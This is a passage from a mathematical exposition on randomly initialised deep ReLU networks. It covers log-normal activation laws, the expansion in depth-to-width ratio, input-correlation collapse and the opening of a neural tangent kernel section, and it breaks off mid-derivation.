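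Hanin and Nica derive the log-normal moments by counting paths, and they also bound the error. They approximate the $k$-th moment of $X$ by $\exp\big(\tfrac12 k(k-1)\beta\big)$, with an error of order $\sum_\ell 1/n_\ell^2$ in the exponent, for every $k$ with $k(k-1)/2$ smaller than the narrowest width. At width 100, this covers moments up to the fourteenth. A small error in the exponent can still cause a sizeable relative error in a high moment.

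The log-normal approximation does not fit very narrow networks, because $X$ is zero whenever a layer is dead and a log-normal variable is never zero. A more detailed form of Hanin and Nica's bound includes a term $\sum_\ell 2^{-n_\ell}$ to account for dead layers. With 100 layers of width 10, about 9% of draws of $X$ are exactly zero, so any log-normal approximation assigns at least that much probability to the wrong values.

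The law also gives the distribution of a single output. Given the last hidden layer, the output is Gaussian with a variance proportional to $X$. If depth and width go to infinity with $L/n \to \xi$, and all weights have the He variance, an output $f$ therefore converges in distribution to

$$f = \sqrt{\frac{2\|x\|^2}{n_0}}\;\, Z_1 \exp\!\left(-\frac{5\xi}{4} + \sqrt{\frac{5\xi}{4}}\; Z_2\right),$$

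where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are independent standard Gaussians. *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies* derives this formula for ReLU and, with other constants, for every activation function that consists of two straight lines meeting at zero. The output is exactly Gaussian only at $\xi = 0$, where the exponential factor equals 1.

### The signal's path through the layers

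The log-normal law describes the last hidden layer. Li, Nica and Roy (2023), in *The Neural Covariance SDE*, describe how the signal gets there. They write the change from one layer to the next as

$$M_{\ell+1} = M_\ell\left(1 + \frac{R_\ell}{\sqrt n}\right),$$

where $R_\ell$ has mean 0 and, for ReLU, variance 5. They then measure position in the network by $t = \ell/n$, so that each layer is a step of length $1/n$. As $n$ grows, the steps become shorter and the jumps smaller, and the whole path $M_{tn}/M_0$ converges to a continuous random process $X_t$ that satisfies

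$$dX_t = \sqrt5\, X_t\, dB_t, \qquad\text{with solution}\qquad X_t = \exp\!\big(\sqrt5\,B_t - \tfrac52 t\big).$$

Here $B_t$ is Brownian motion, a continuous random walk whose value at time $t$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $t$. The process $X_t$ is a geometric Brownian motion, and at $t = L/n$ it reproduces the log-normal law.

The infinite-width argument applies the law of large numbers to each layer and replaces the factor $1 + R_\ell/\sqrt n$ by 1. This causes an error of order $\sqrt{5/n}$ in each layer, which vanishes as the width $n$ grows. Over $L$ layers the errors add up like the steps of a random walk, to about $\sqrt{5L/n}$. This total does not vanish if the depth grows in proportion to the width, so the argument fails in that case.

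The process also describes how different layers vary together. The change in $\ln M$ between layers $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ is independent of everything before $\ell_1$ and has variance $5(\ell_2 - \ell_1)/n$. Given the layers so far, the average of the next $M_\ell$ equals the current one, so by a standard inequality for such processes, the chance that $M_\ell$ ever reaches $a$ times its starting value is at most $1/a$. For the geometric Brownian motion over unlimited time, the chance is exactly $1/a$. So, at any depth, at most one draw in ten has a layer whose mean squared activation is ten times that of the input.

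### Why the order of the limits matters

If the width goes to infinity first, at a fixed depth, every layer factor converges to 1, so $\ln X$ converges to 0 and stays there as the depth then grows. If the depth goes to infinity first, at a fixed width, $\ln X$ goes to $-\infty$ because the average of $\ln F_\ell$ is negative. $X$ therefore goes to 0 and stays there as the width then grows. If both grow together with $L/n \to \xi$, $\ln X$ converges to a Gaussian with mean $-5\xi/2$ and variance $5\xi$.

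Hanin and Nica make the point with a network that has no activation functions. In that case $X$ has the distribution of a product of independent terms $\chi^2_n/n$, and the constant is 2 in place of 5. (They print $+\infty$ for the limit in which the depth grows first. The sign should be negative, because the average of the logarithm of a random factor with mean 1 is below zero.)

Mathematicians knew from work on products of random matrices that these limits do not commute. Such a product stretches different directions at different exponential rates. In the results for Gaussian matrices that Hanin and Nica review, the overall distribution of the rates is the same whichever limit is taken first, but finer features, such as the fluctuations of the largest rate, depend on the order.

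### The expansion in L/n

When the depth is much smaller than the width, the network is close to its infinite-width limit, and one can calculate the leading correction to that limit for almost any activation function. Roberts and Yaida's book, written with Hanin, develops this method from Yaida's 2019 calculation, using physicists' reasoning without full proofs. *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies* proves the recursion below.

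The recursion follows the four-neuron correlation. Its simplest form takes two different neurons $i$ and $j$ of the same layer and multiplies four pre-activations, two from each:

$$V_\ell = \mathbb{E}\big[z_i^2 z_j^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[z_i^2\big]\,\mathbb{E}\big[z_j^2\big].$$

In an infinitely wide network the two neurons are independent and $V_\ell$ is zero. At finite width both depend on the same previous layer. If that layer's activations happen to be large, $z_i^2$ and $z_j^2$ both tend to be large, so $V_\ell$ is positive. For an activation function $\phi$,

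$$V_{\ell+1} = \frac{C^2}{n_\ell}\Big(\langle\phi^4\rangle - \langle\phi^2\rangle^2\Big) + \chi^2\, V_\ell + O\!\left(\frac1{n^2}\right), \qquad \chi = \frac{C}{2}\,\big\langle (\phi^2)'' \big\rangle .$$

Here $C$ is the weight variance times the number of inputs to the neuron, and $C = 2$ under He initialisation. The angle brackets are averages over a Gaussian pre-activation with the infinite-width variance $K$. The recursion starts from $V_1 = 0$ because the first layer's pre-activations are exactly independent.

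The $1/n_\ell$ term is the randomness that layer $\ell$ adds because it averages over a finite number of neurons. The $\chi^2V_\ell$ term is the randomness from earlier layers, where $\chi$ measures how strongly a small change in one layer's variance affects the next layer's variance. Fluctuations from earlier layers would grow exponentially with depth if $\chi$ were fixed above 1 and decay to zero if it were fixed below 1.

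For ReLU the new randomness per layer is $5K^2/n_\ell$, by the calculation that gave the layer factor its variance of $5/n_\ell$. The second derivative of $\phi^2$ is 2 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so its average is 1, and $\chi = 1$. Old fluctuations therefore pass on unchanged while each layer adds the same amount, which gives

$$\frac{V_{L+1}}{K^2} = 5\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac1{n_\ell} = \frac{5L}{n} \quad\text{for equal widths.}$$

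This ratio is the variance of $X$. For ReLU the scaling property also gives the exact recursion, which shows what the approximation leaves out:

$$V_{\ell+1} = V_\ell + \frac5n\big(K^2 + V_\ell\big).$$

The randomness each layer adds is proportional to $K^2 + V_\ell$, the mean fourth power of the signal's scale, while the first-order recursion uses only $K^2$. The recursion therefore omits a term $5V_\ell/n$, which is of order $1/n^2$ in any one layer. But $V_\ell$ grows in proportion to $\ell$, so over the whole network the omitted terms add up to about $25L^2/(2n^2)$, relative to $K^2$. At $L = n$ that is 12.5, more than the first-order result of 5.

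Terms of order $1/n^k$ often grow like $L^k$, so a large width makes them small only if $L/n$ is also small. The proof of the recursion has the same limitation, because the constant in its error term can depend on the layer. For the second moment of $X$, the series is the binomial expansion of $(1+5/n)^L$, so its terms can be checked directly. At $L = n = 100$ the exact value is 132. Stopping the series after the first-order term gives 6, after the third gives 39, and after the eighth gives 125, which is about 5% short.

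The relative error of the first-order variance is about $5L/(2n)$ when $L/n$ is small. It is 5% at $L/n = 0.02$ and about 20% at $L/n = 0.1$.

For ReLU with one input, the exact formula is just as simple, so there is little reason to accept this error. The expansion is useful for activation functions without the scaling property. For tanh at its balanced weight variance, the same recursion gives $2L/(3n)$ in place of $5L/n$ when the network is deep. Hanin also derived recursions for the sixth and eighth cumulants, higher-order measures of the departure from a Gaussian. For tanh, these cumulants also depend on depth and width through $L/n$. Hanin conjectures that every activation function with a balanced initialisation has a joint limit that depends only on $L/n$ and on the function. So far the proof covers ReLU and its relatives.

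### How close the output is to a Gaussian

The expansion assumes that a network's output is nearly Gaussian. We can check this at one input by using the output formula above to compare the output with a Gaussian of the same variance. The largest gap between the two cumulative distribution functions is about 0.03 at $L/n = 0.1$ and about 0.2 at $L/n = 1$. When the ratio is small, the gap is roughly $0.34\,L/n$, so it goes to zero if and only if the ratio does.

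Much less has been proved for general weights. *Wide neural networks with general weights* bounds the distance between the output and its Gaussian limit for independent weights that need not be Gaussian or even symmetric. The result holds for any activation function with bounded slope. For one input and a fixed depth, the bound is of order $\sqrt S$, both for the largest gap between the distribution functions and for the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Earlier work proved the faster rate $S$ for Gaussian weights.

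The advantage of the new bound is that its dependence on depth is explicit, which makes it possible to let depth and width grow together. The dependence is steep, however. The bound goes to zero only if the depth grows no faster than about $(\log_2 n)^{1/3}$. The precise condition is

$$L \le \Big(\big(\tfrac12 - \varepsilon\big)\log_2 n\Big)^{1/3}$$

for some positive $\varepsilon$, and the distance then shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-\varepsilon}$. Even for a width of a million, the right-hand side is only a little over 2. The theorem also requires the weights to have a finite moment of order $5\cdot2^{L+1}$, which is the 10,240th at ten layers, and Gaussian biases of non-zero variance. The usual ReLU initialisation has zero biases, so it falls outside the general theorem.

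The same paper also gives a bound of order $\sqrt{L/n}$ for ReLU networks with Gaussian weights and zero biases, so for these networks the Gaussian approximation holds whenever $L/n$ goes to zero, however the depth grows. Hanin and Nica's log-normal law gives the same threshold for the squared length when the weights are symmetric and non-Gaussian. The cube root of a logarithm is therefore most likely a limitation of the proof method, and the paper that gives the general bound notes that it is not sharp.

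### Fixed width and unlimited depth

A third description keeps the width fixed and lets the depth grow. Kogler and colleagues proved two limit theorems for networks without biases that use leaky ReLU, $\phi(x) = \max(x, \alpha x)$, with a non-zero leak $\alpha$. All layers, including the input, have the same width $n$. Under conditions on the weights, there is a number $\lambda$ such that

$$\frac1L \ln\frac{\|a^{(L)}\|}{\|a^{(0)}\|} \;\longrightarrow\; \lambda \qquad\text{as } L \to \infty$$

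in almost every random draw. This is a law of large numbers, and $\lambda$ is the Lyapunov exponent. If $\lambda$ is negative the signal vanishes exponentially with depth, and if it is positive the signal explodes. A central limit theorem describes the variation around this trend:

$$\frac{\ln\|a^{(L)}\| - L\lambda}{\sqrt L} \;\longrightarrow\; \mathcal{N}(0, \gamma^2)$$

for some number $\gamma$ that depends on the weights, the width and the leak. Kogler and colleagues simulated networks only two neurons wide, with a leak of 0.1, and found that the Gaussian shape was already visible after four layers.

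For Gaussian weights the law of large numbers is the ordinary one, applied to the independent logarithms of the layer factors. Other weights make the proof harder because the factor for a layer depends on the direction of the activation vector that enters it. The main step is to show that the distribution of this direction converges exponentially fast to one that does not depend on the input. The proof assumes that every weight is independent, with a finite variance and a bounded probability density that stays positive around zero. (It also allows random orthogonal matrices.)

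The condition around zero rules out weights that are always positive. With weights drawn uniformly between 0 and some positive number, and a leak $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, an input of positive numbers stays positive through every layer. An input of negative numbers stays negative and is multiplied by an extra factor $\alpha$ at each layer. The two inputs have different growth rates, so no single $\lambda$ exists.

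The proof also needs the scaling property, which tanh lacks. In Kogler and colleagues' simulations of tanh networks, the logarithm of the length, divided by $\sqrt L$, was not close to Gaussian.

#### The exponent for Gaussian weights

For independent Gaussian weights with standard deviation $\sigma$, one can calculate $\lambda$ from a single layer. A unit vector enters the layer, and the squared length that comes out is $\sigma^2 s$, where $s = \sum_i \phi(g_i)^2$ and the $g_i$ are independent standard Gaussians. The average of $\ln s$ follows from an identity that holds for every positive $s$:

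$$\ln s = \int_0^\infty \frac{e^{-t} - e^{-st}}{t}\,dt .$$

The neurons are independent, so the average of $e^{-st}$ is a product of $n$ equal terms. Each $g_i$ is positive half of the time, which contributes $(1+2t)^{-1/2}$, and negative half of the time, which contributes $(1+2\alpha^2t)^{-1/2}$. Taking half of the result, because $\lambda$ refers to the length and not its square, gives

$$\lambda = \ln\sigma + \int_0^\infty \frac{1}{2t}\left[e^{-t} - \frac{1}{2^n}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+2t}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+2\alpha^2 t}}\right)^{\!n}\,\right]dt .$$

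A computer can evaluate the integral easily at any width. For wide layers Kogler and colleagues also derive an expansion. Under He initialisation, which for leaky ReLU means a weight variance of $2/(n(1+\alpha^2))$, it becomes

$$\lambda = -\frac{C_\alpha}{4n} + O\!\left(\frac{1}{n^2}\right), \qquad C_\alpha = \frac{5 - 2\alpha^2 + 5\alpha^4}{(1+\alpha^2)^2}.$$

The constant $C_\alpha$ is $n$ times the variance of the layer factor for leaky ReLU. It equals 2 at $\alpha = 1$, where the network has no activation function, and tends to 5 as the leak goes to zero. Because $X$ is a squared length, the drift of $\ln X$ per layer is $2\lambda$, which tends to $-5/(2n)$ in the same limit. Over $L$ layers the drift adds up to $-5L/(2n)$, as in the log-normal law.

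With a leak of 0.01, which is close to pure ReLU, the integral and the leading term $-5/(4n)$ compare as follows:

| Width $n$ | $\lambda$ from the integral | $-5/(4n)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.435 | −0.625 |
| 8 | −0.214 | −0.156 |
| 16 | −0.088 | −0.078 |
| 32 | −0.041 | −0.039 |
| 64 | −0.020 | −0.020 |
| 128 | −0.010 | −0.010 |

The drift of the log-normal law is accurate to about 5% at width 32 but far too small in magnitude at width 2.

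#### Why the theorems leave out pure ReLU

The agreement with the log-normal law depends on letting the width grow before the leak shrinks. At a fixed width $n$, $\lambda$ goes to $-\infty$ as the leak $\alpha$ goes to zero. With probability $2^{-n}$, every neuron in a layer has a negative input and the length of the activation vector shrinks by an extra factor $\alpha$, which contributes $2^{-n}\ln\alpha$ to $\lambda$. At width 1, reducing the leak from 0.1 to 0.01 should therefore change $\lambda$ by $\tfrac12\ln 0.1 \approx -1.15$, and Kogler and colleagues calculate a fall from −1.445 to −2.591. At width 64, the same reduction leaves $\lambda$ unchanged to three decimal places.

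In a pure ReLU network, a layer is dead if all its inputs are negative. Almost every draw of a deep enough network has a dead layer, so no finite $\lambda$ exists and the theorems fail. At width 100, however, the first dead layer appears after about $10^{30}$ layers on average. For draws without a dead layer, the logarithms of the factors are independent and finite, and the ordinary law of large numbers applies.

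#### How deep a network must be for the exponent to matter

The Lyapunov exponent describes a trend, which predicts little about a single network unless it is larger than the random variation. Under the log-normal law, $\ln X$ falls by $5L/(2n)$ on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{5L/n}$. Both equal 2 at $L/n = 0.8$. At smaller ratios, the variation between draws is larger than the typical shrinkage. At much larger ratios, the shrinkage dominates, and the signal is much shorter at the end than at the start in nearly every draw.

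### The approximations at width 100

The table compares the approximations for He-initialised ReLU networks with 100 neurons in each layer. The mean and the exact second moment come from the product of layer factors.

| Quantity | 10 layers | 50 layers | 200 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L/n$ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Mean of $X$, exact | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second moment, exact | 1.63 | 11.5 | 17,300 |
| Second moment, first order in $L/n$ | 1.5 | 3.5 | 11 |
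| Second moment, log-normal | 1.65 | 12.2 | 22,000 |
| Median of $X$, log-normal | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.007 |
| Share of draws with $X > 1$, log-normal | 36% | 21% | 6% |

At width 100, the first-order expansion is reasonable for 10 layers but useless for 200, where it is too small by a factor of more than 1,500. The log-normal second moment is too large by 1% at 10 layers, 6% at 50 and 27% at 200. This error grows with $L/n^2$, so it is smaller in a wider network with the same depth-to-width ratio. With 2,000 layers of 1,000 neurons, the exact second moment is 21,500, and the log-normal value is less than 3% too large.

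The log-normal law is more accurate for the median. At 200 layers it predicts a median of 0.007, and the second-order term in the drift lowers the true value to about 0.006. This error is small compared with the spread of $X$, since about 90% of draws at this depth fall between 0.00004 and 1.2.

The mean of $X$ is 1 at every depth, but the median falls by a factor of more than 100 between 10 and 200 layers. Under the log-normal law at 200 layers, half of the mean comes from draws with $X$ above 148, and only about one draw in 1,300 is that large. The average over a few hundred such networks would therefore usually be well below 1. Half of the second moment comes from values of $X$ above three million, which occur less than once in a billion draws, so no practical amount of sampling can measure it directly.

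A different weight variance can hold the median at 1 instead of the mean. Kogler and colleagues propose an initialisation that does this by setting $\lambda$ to zero. At width 100, it requires only a 2.5% increase in weight variance. Over 200 layers, that increase multiplies every draw by about 150, so the median rises to about 1 and the mean to about 150. No weight variance can hold both at 1, and none changes the spread. At 200 layers, the 95th percentile of $X$ is about 33,000 times the 5th.

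## Several inputs: why deep networks stop telling them apart

A network must respond differently to different inputs if it is to learn anything, and a deep ReLU network with random weights hardly does so, even when its activations have the right size. For two inputs $x$ and $x'$, with activations $a^{(\ell)}$ and $a'^{(\ell)}$ in layer $\ell$, the input correlation is the cosine of the angle $\theta_\ell$ between the two activation vectors:

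$$\rho_\ell = \cos\theta_\ell = \frac{a^{(\ell)}\cdot a'^{(\ell)}}{\|a^{(\ell)}\|\,\|a'^{(\ell)}\|}.$$

At $\rho_\ell = 1$ the vectors point the same way, and with zero biases no later layer can separate their directions again.

### The map at infinite width

Both inputs pass through the same weights. Given layer $\ell-1$, the two pre-activations of a neuron in layer $\ell$ are therefore jointly Gaussian, with correlation $\rho_{\ell-1}$. ReLU's scaling property removes the lengths of the two vectors from the calculation. In an infinitely wide layer the average over neurons equals its expected value, which Cho and Saul worked out in 2009:

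$$\rho_\ell = f(\rho_{\ell-1}) = \frac{\sin\theta + (\pi - \theta)\cos\theta}{\pi} = \rho_{\ell-1} + \frac{\sin\theta - \theta\cos\theta}{\pi}, \qquad \theta = \theta_{\ell-1}.$$

The last fraction is zero at $\theta = 0$, and its numerator has derivative $\theta\sin\theta$, which is positive between 0 and $\pi$. So every pair moves closer together at every layer, unless its correlation is already 1. This happens because ReLU outputs are never negative, and two vectors of non-negative numbers cannot point in opposite directions. Exactly opposite inputs become orthogonal after one layer and have a correlation of $1/\pi \approx 0.32$ after the next.

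Take a starting correlation of 0.3. The angle is 1.266 radians and its sine is 0.954, so the first layer gives $(0.954 + 1.875 \times 0.3)/\pi = 0.483$. That corresponds to an angle of 1.067, and the second layer gives $(0.876 + 2.075 \times 0.483)/\pi = 0.598$. Continuing in this way:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\rho_\ell$ | 0.300 | 0.483 | 0.598 | 0.676 | 0.774 | 0.884 | 0.988 | 0.9965 |
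| Gap $1-\rho_\ell$ | 0.700 | 0.517 | 0.402 | 0.324 | 0.226 | 0.116 | 0.012 | 0.0035 |

For small angles $\sin\theta - \theta\cos\theta \approx \theta^3/3$ and $1 - \rho \approx \theta^2/2$, so the angle falls by about $\theta^2/(3\pi)$ per layer. Equivalently, $1/\theta$ grows by $1/(3\pi)$ per layer, which gives

$$\theta_\ell \approx \frac{3\pi}{\ell}, \qquad 1 - \rho_\ell \approx \frac{9\pi^2}{2\ell^2} \approx \frac{44}{\ell^2}.$$

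Doubling the depth therefore cuts the gap to a quarter. The approximation becomes accurate slowly. At layer 100 it gives a gap of 0.0044, while the true value is 0.0035. The starting correlation does not appear in the formula and has little effect in practice. After 100 layers, pairs that began with correlations of −1, 0.3 and 0.9 have gaps of 0.0036, 0.0035 and 0.0029, respectively.

This collapse happens at infinite width, where $L/n$ is zero, so depth alone causes it. Changing the weight variance doesn't help, because it scales both activation vectors by the same factor and doesn't change the angle between them.

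A different activation function can help. Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026), in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*, study smooth, bounded functions such as tanh in networks that are first infinitely wide and then infinitely deep. If the function's second derivative is zero at the origin, and the weight variance is balanced with zero biases, the final correlation still depends on the initial one at unlimited depth. The tanh signal shrinks slowly from layer to layer at this setting, so tanh acts more and more like the identity, which preserves angles. ReLU has a kink at zero and looks the same at every scale, so its layers never become more linear. (Shaped activations get round this by moving ReLU towards the identity as the network grows.)

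### What finite width adds

With one input, the product of layer factors gives exact results at any width. *Para-Gaussian Approximations of Random Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that no exact formula exists for a ReLU network with two distinct inputs, so the results here are expansions for wide layers. Li and colleagues extend the infinite-width map by two terms:

$$\rho_{\ell+1} \approx f(\rho_\ell) + \frac{\mu(\rho_\ell)}{n} + \frac{\sigma(\rho_\ell)}{\sqrt n}\,\xi_\ell ,$$

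where the $\xi_\ell$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The functions $\mu$ and $\sigma$ come from averages of products of ReLU outputs. Li and Nica (2023), in *Differential Equation Scaling Limits of Shaped and Unshaped Neural Networks*, expand them near $\rho = 1$. For the gap $\varepsilon_\ell = 1 - \rho_\ell$, the leading terms are

$$\varepsilon_{\ell+1} \approx \varepsilon_\ell\left(1 - \frac{2\sqrt2}{3\pi}\sqrt{\varepsilon_\ell} + \frac{2}{n} + \frac{2\sqrt2}{\sqrt n}\,\xi_\ell\right).$$

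The noise speeds up the collapse because it multiplies the gap. The $2/n$ term widens the gap on average. At width 100 the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.28 per layer. As with the layer factors $F_\ell$, the noise lowers the average logarithm of the gap by half the noise variance, here $4/n$. Adding the $+2/n$ term leaves a drift of $-2/n$ per layer.

Li and colleagues describe the effect as a trap. Noise can push a correlation close to 1, but the noise there is tiny, so it rarely pushes the correlation back out. Physicists call such a state absorbing. Tamai, Okubo and colleagues (2023) draw the same analogy in *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks*, mostly for tanh-type networks, because two signals that coincide in one layer coincide in all later ones.

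The average gap and the typical gap thus respond to width in opposite ways. Caesar uses a difference of this kind to explain conflicting results about the weight variance that preserves the distance between nearby inputs in tanh networks. Calculations of averages over networks showed no shift in this variance at first order in $1/n$, but simulations of single networks showed an upward shift. The results differ because a single simulated network shows typical rather than average behaviour.

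### The angle formula

Jakub and Nica (2023), in *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, obtain the typical behaviour directly by following $\ln\sin^2\theta_\ell$. For small angles and wide layers,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ln\sin^2\theta_{\ell+1} \,\big|\, \theta_\ell\big] \approx \ln\sin^2\theta_\ell - \frac{2\theta_\ell}{3\pi} - \frac{2}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}\big[\ln\sin^2\theta_{\ell+1} \,\big|\, \theta_\ell\big] \approx \frac{8}{n}.$$

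The term $2\theta_\ell/(3\pi)$ describes the collapse at infinite width, and the other two terms match the drift and variance from the expansion above. The derivation has four steps.

1. Given $\theta_\ell$, the pre-activations of the two inputs at neuron $i$ are, up to scale, standard Gaussians $G_i$ and $\hat G_i$ with correlation $\cos\theta_\ell$, independent from neuron to neuron.
2. The squared area of the parallelogram that two vectors span equals the product of their squared lengths and $\sin^2$ of the angle between them. Let $R$ be the factor by which the layer changes the product of the two squared lengths. Then

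$$R\,\sin^2\theta_{\ell+1} = \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\mathrm{ReLU}(G_i)\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat G_j) - \mathrm{ReLU}(G_j)\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat G_i)\Big)^2 .$$

3. Both $R$ and $R\sin^2\theta_{\ell+1}$ are averages over many neurons, so each stays close to its mean, and its average logarithm follows from its mean and variance as it did for $F_\ell$. Subtracting the result for $R$ leaves the average of $\ln\sin^2\theta_{\ell+1}$.
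4. The means and variances depend only on the moments $J_{a,b} = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ReLU}(G)^a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat G)^b]$. Integration by parts gives a recursion for these, $J_{a,b} = (a-1)J_{a-2,b} + b\cos\theta\,J_{a-1,b-1}$, which starts from known formulas.

When the angle is very small, the finite-width terms also follow from a shorter argument. Both inputs then switch on the same $K$ neurons, where $K$ is about $n/2$. The squared length of the signal after the layer is proportional to $\chi^2_K$, a sum of $K$ squared Gaussians. The part of the difference between the inputs that lies at right angles to the signal has one direction fewer available, so its squared length is proportional to an independent $\chi^2_{K-1}$. Hence

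$$\frac{\sin^2\theta_{\ell+1}}{\sin^2\theta_\ell} \approx \frac{\chi^2_{K-1}}{\chi^2_K}.$$

The logarithm of this ratio has a mean of about $-1/K = -2/n$ and a variance of about $4/K = 8/n$. Jakub and Nica state the drift in a longer form that keeps some terms of order $1/n^2$ and omits others. At width 100 their form gives 0.029, while the ratio above gives 0.021, so $2/n$, which gives 0.020, is the better choice.

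If the widths differ, the drifts add up to $2S$, and the typical angle shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-S}$. At fixed width this is exponential decay in depth, whereas the infinite-width map gives only $1/\ell$. Jakub and Nica call the two predictions qualitatively different, but exponential decay takes over only at a depth comparable to the width, because at smaller depths the infinite-width term $2\theta_\ell/(3\pi) \approx 2/\ell$ is larger than $2/n$.

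### Separating depth from the ratio

Li and Nica show that, in wide networks, $\ell^2(1-\rho_\ell)$ follows a random process that depends only on $t = \ell/n$. (The drift in their main equation has a sign error, but the logarithmic version that they simulate is correct.) The small-angle equation has an explicit solution, with $B_s$ a Brownian motion:

$$1 - \rho_L \;\approx\; \frac{9\pi^2}{2L^2}\left(\frac1t\int_0^t e^{\,s + \sqrt2\,B_s}\,ds\right)^{-2}, \qquad t = \frac Ln .$$

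The first factor depends on depth alone, and the second is random and depends only on the depth-to-width ratio. For small ratios the typical value of the second factor is about $e^{-4t/3}$, and at $L = n$ it is about a quarter. For two inputs with a starting correlation of 0.3 and a network of 100 layers, this gives roughly:

| Width | $L/n$ | Typical gap $1-\rho_L$ |
|---|---|---|
| infinite | 0 | 0.0035 |
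| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.0031 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 0.0017 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.0008 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.0002 |

Reducing the width from infinity to 100 divides the gap by about four, while increasing the depth from 10 layers to 100 at infinite width divides it by more than thirty. A deep ReLU network loses most of the difference in direction between its inputs however wide it is. Extra width mainly removes the additional loss caused by finite width and the variation between random initialisations.

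### A whole data set

Balanced initialisation keeps the variance of a pre-activation constant over random networks and inputs together. Luther and Seung (2019), in *Sample Variance Decay in Randomly Initialized ReLU Networks*, split this total variance in two:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{variance over inputs} + (\text{mean over inputs})^2,$$

with both terms on the right averaged over networks. At infinite width, for inputs with independent entries of mean 0 and variance 1, different inputs are orthogonal to begin with. The share of the total that comes from the variance over inputs is then just the gap $1-\rho$ in the previous layer. It starts at 100% and falls to a little over 1% by layer 50.

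At that depth a neuron's pre-activation has the right typical size, but its mean over the data set is about nine times its spread. Most neurons are on for nearly every input or off for nearly every input, so the layer acts almost linearly on the data. The output vectors for different inputs are nearly parallel, and an untrained classifier of this kind assigns almost every image to the same class.

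Luther and Seung then measured the ratio of mean to spread in random networks of 50 layers, with widths from 30 to 3,000. The ratio was below the infinite-width curve, but closer to it in wider networks. This seems to contradict Jakub and Nica, because a lower ratio means narrow networks keep their inputs further apart.

Differences in length probably explain this, because the variance over inputs includes them while the cosine compares only directions. At infinite width, inputs that start with equal lengths keep equal lengths. At finite width, each layer multiplies an input's length by a random factor, which differs between inputs until they align. After that, the inputs grow or shrink together, so the differences in length remain. For two orthogonal inputs after 50 layers of 100 neurons, the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths has a standard deviation of about 0.4. Differences of that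 size alone would limit the mean-to-spread ratio to about 3. Narrow networks therefore align directions faster but leave larger differences in length.

Variation over a data set can also disappear because every output shrinks towards zero. Grzejdziak-Zdziarski, Tax and Loog (2026) prove in *The Vanishing Empirical Variance in Randomly Initialized Deep ReLU Networks* that the kurtosis of the output grows without limit with depth for all symmetric weight distributions, not only Gaussian ones, provided the widths are bounded and at least 2. The result also holds for leaky ReLU. They conclude from this that the variance of the outputs over any finite data set goes to zero in probability, although the theoretical variance stays constant.

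That last step relies on an approximate distribution for the empirical variance, and growing kurtosis alone does not justify the step. A quantity can have a huge kurtosis because of very rare outliers and still vary by ordinary amounts the rest of the time. The conclusion still holds for Gaussian weights, because at fixed width $\ln X$ drifts to minus infinity as depth grows, so the outputs for all inputs go to zero together.

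Shrinking outputs and aligned inputs look alike in a plot of output variance, but they have different causes and remedies:

- With 50 layers of 3,000 neurons, $L/n$ is 0.017 and the outputs have about the right size. The inputs have nearly the same direction, and rescaling the weights cannot change that.
- With 50 layers of 10 neurons, $L/n$ is 5 and the typical squared length is less than a hundred-thousandth of its starting value. The inputs have also aligned. A larger weight variance can restore the typical size, but it leaves the angles as they are.

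Caesar measured how well a random network preserves the similarity between inputs. The test sent 128 pairs, with initial gaps from 0.001 to 1, through the same network and estimated how much information, in bits per pair, the final gap gives about the initial one. In tanh networks that compressed the gaps weakly enough, this information depended only on the ratio of depth to width, roughly as $\tfrac12\log_2(1 + 1.2\,n/L)$, which gives about 1.9 bits at $L/n = 0.1$ and 0.6 bits at $L/n = 1$. Compression builds up with depth, and stronger compression reduced the information further. The weight and bias variances of a tanh network can be set to limit this compression. Plain ReLU has no such setting, and it preserved between 1.3 and 4.6 times fewer bits.

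## The tangent kernel and the first steps of gradient descent

A gradient step on one input also changes the output at every other input, because all inputs pass through the same weights. The neural tangent kernel measures the size of this effect. At initialisation, the kernel varies between random draws of the weights, and this variation grows with the depth-to-width ratio $L/n$. The ratio also affects how much the kernel changes once training starts.

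### How one step changes the output

Let $f(x)$ be the output of a network with a single output neuron, and let $\theta_p$ run over all its weights and biases. A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ on training inputs $x_1, \dots, x_m$ moves each parameter by

$$\Delta\theta_p = -\eta \sum_i \frac{\partial C}{\partial f(x_i)}\,\frac{\partial f(x_i)}{\partial\theta_p}.$$

For small steps, the output at any input $x$ changes by $\sum_p \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial\theta_p}\Delta\theta_p$. Putting the two together gives

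$$\Delta f(x) = -\eta\sum_i \Theta(x, x_i)\,\frac{\partial C}{\partial f(x_i)}, \qquad \Theta(x,x') = \sum_p \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial\theta_p}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial\theta_p}.$$

$\Theta$ is the neural tangent kernel, and its diagonal value $\Theta(x,x)$ is the squared length of the gradient at $x$. With one training input and the loss $\tfrac12(f-y)^2$, each step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the error $f-y$ by $1 - \eta\,\Theta(x,x)$. The error shrinks if $\eta\,\Theta(x,x)$ is between 0 and 2 and grows if it is above 2, so a learning rate that works for one random initialisation can fail for another with a larger kernel.

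The theory usually writes each hidden weight as $\sqrt{2/n_{\ell-1}}\,w$, where $w$ is a standard Gaussian, and trains $w$. The network starts out exactly the same, but the weights effectively have a learning rate inversely proportional to the width. Let $\delta^{(\ell)}$ be the derivative of the output $f$, rather than the loss, with respect to the pre-activations of layer $\ell$. The gradient formula for a single weight then gives

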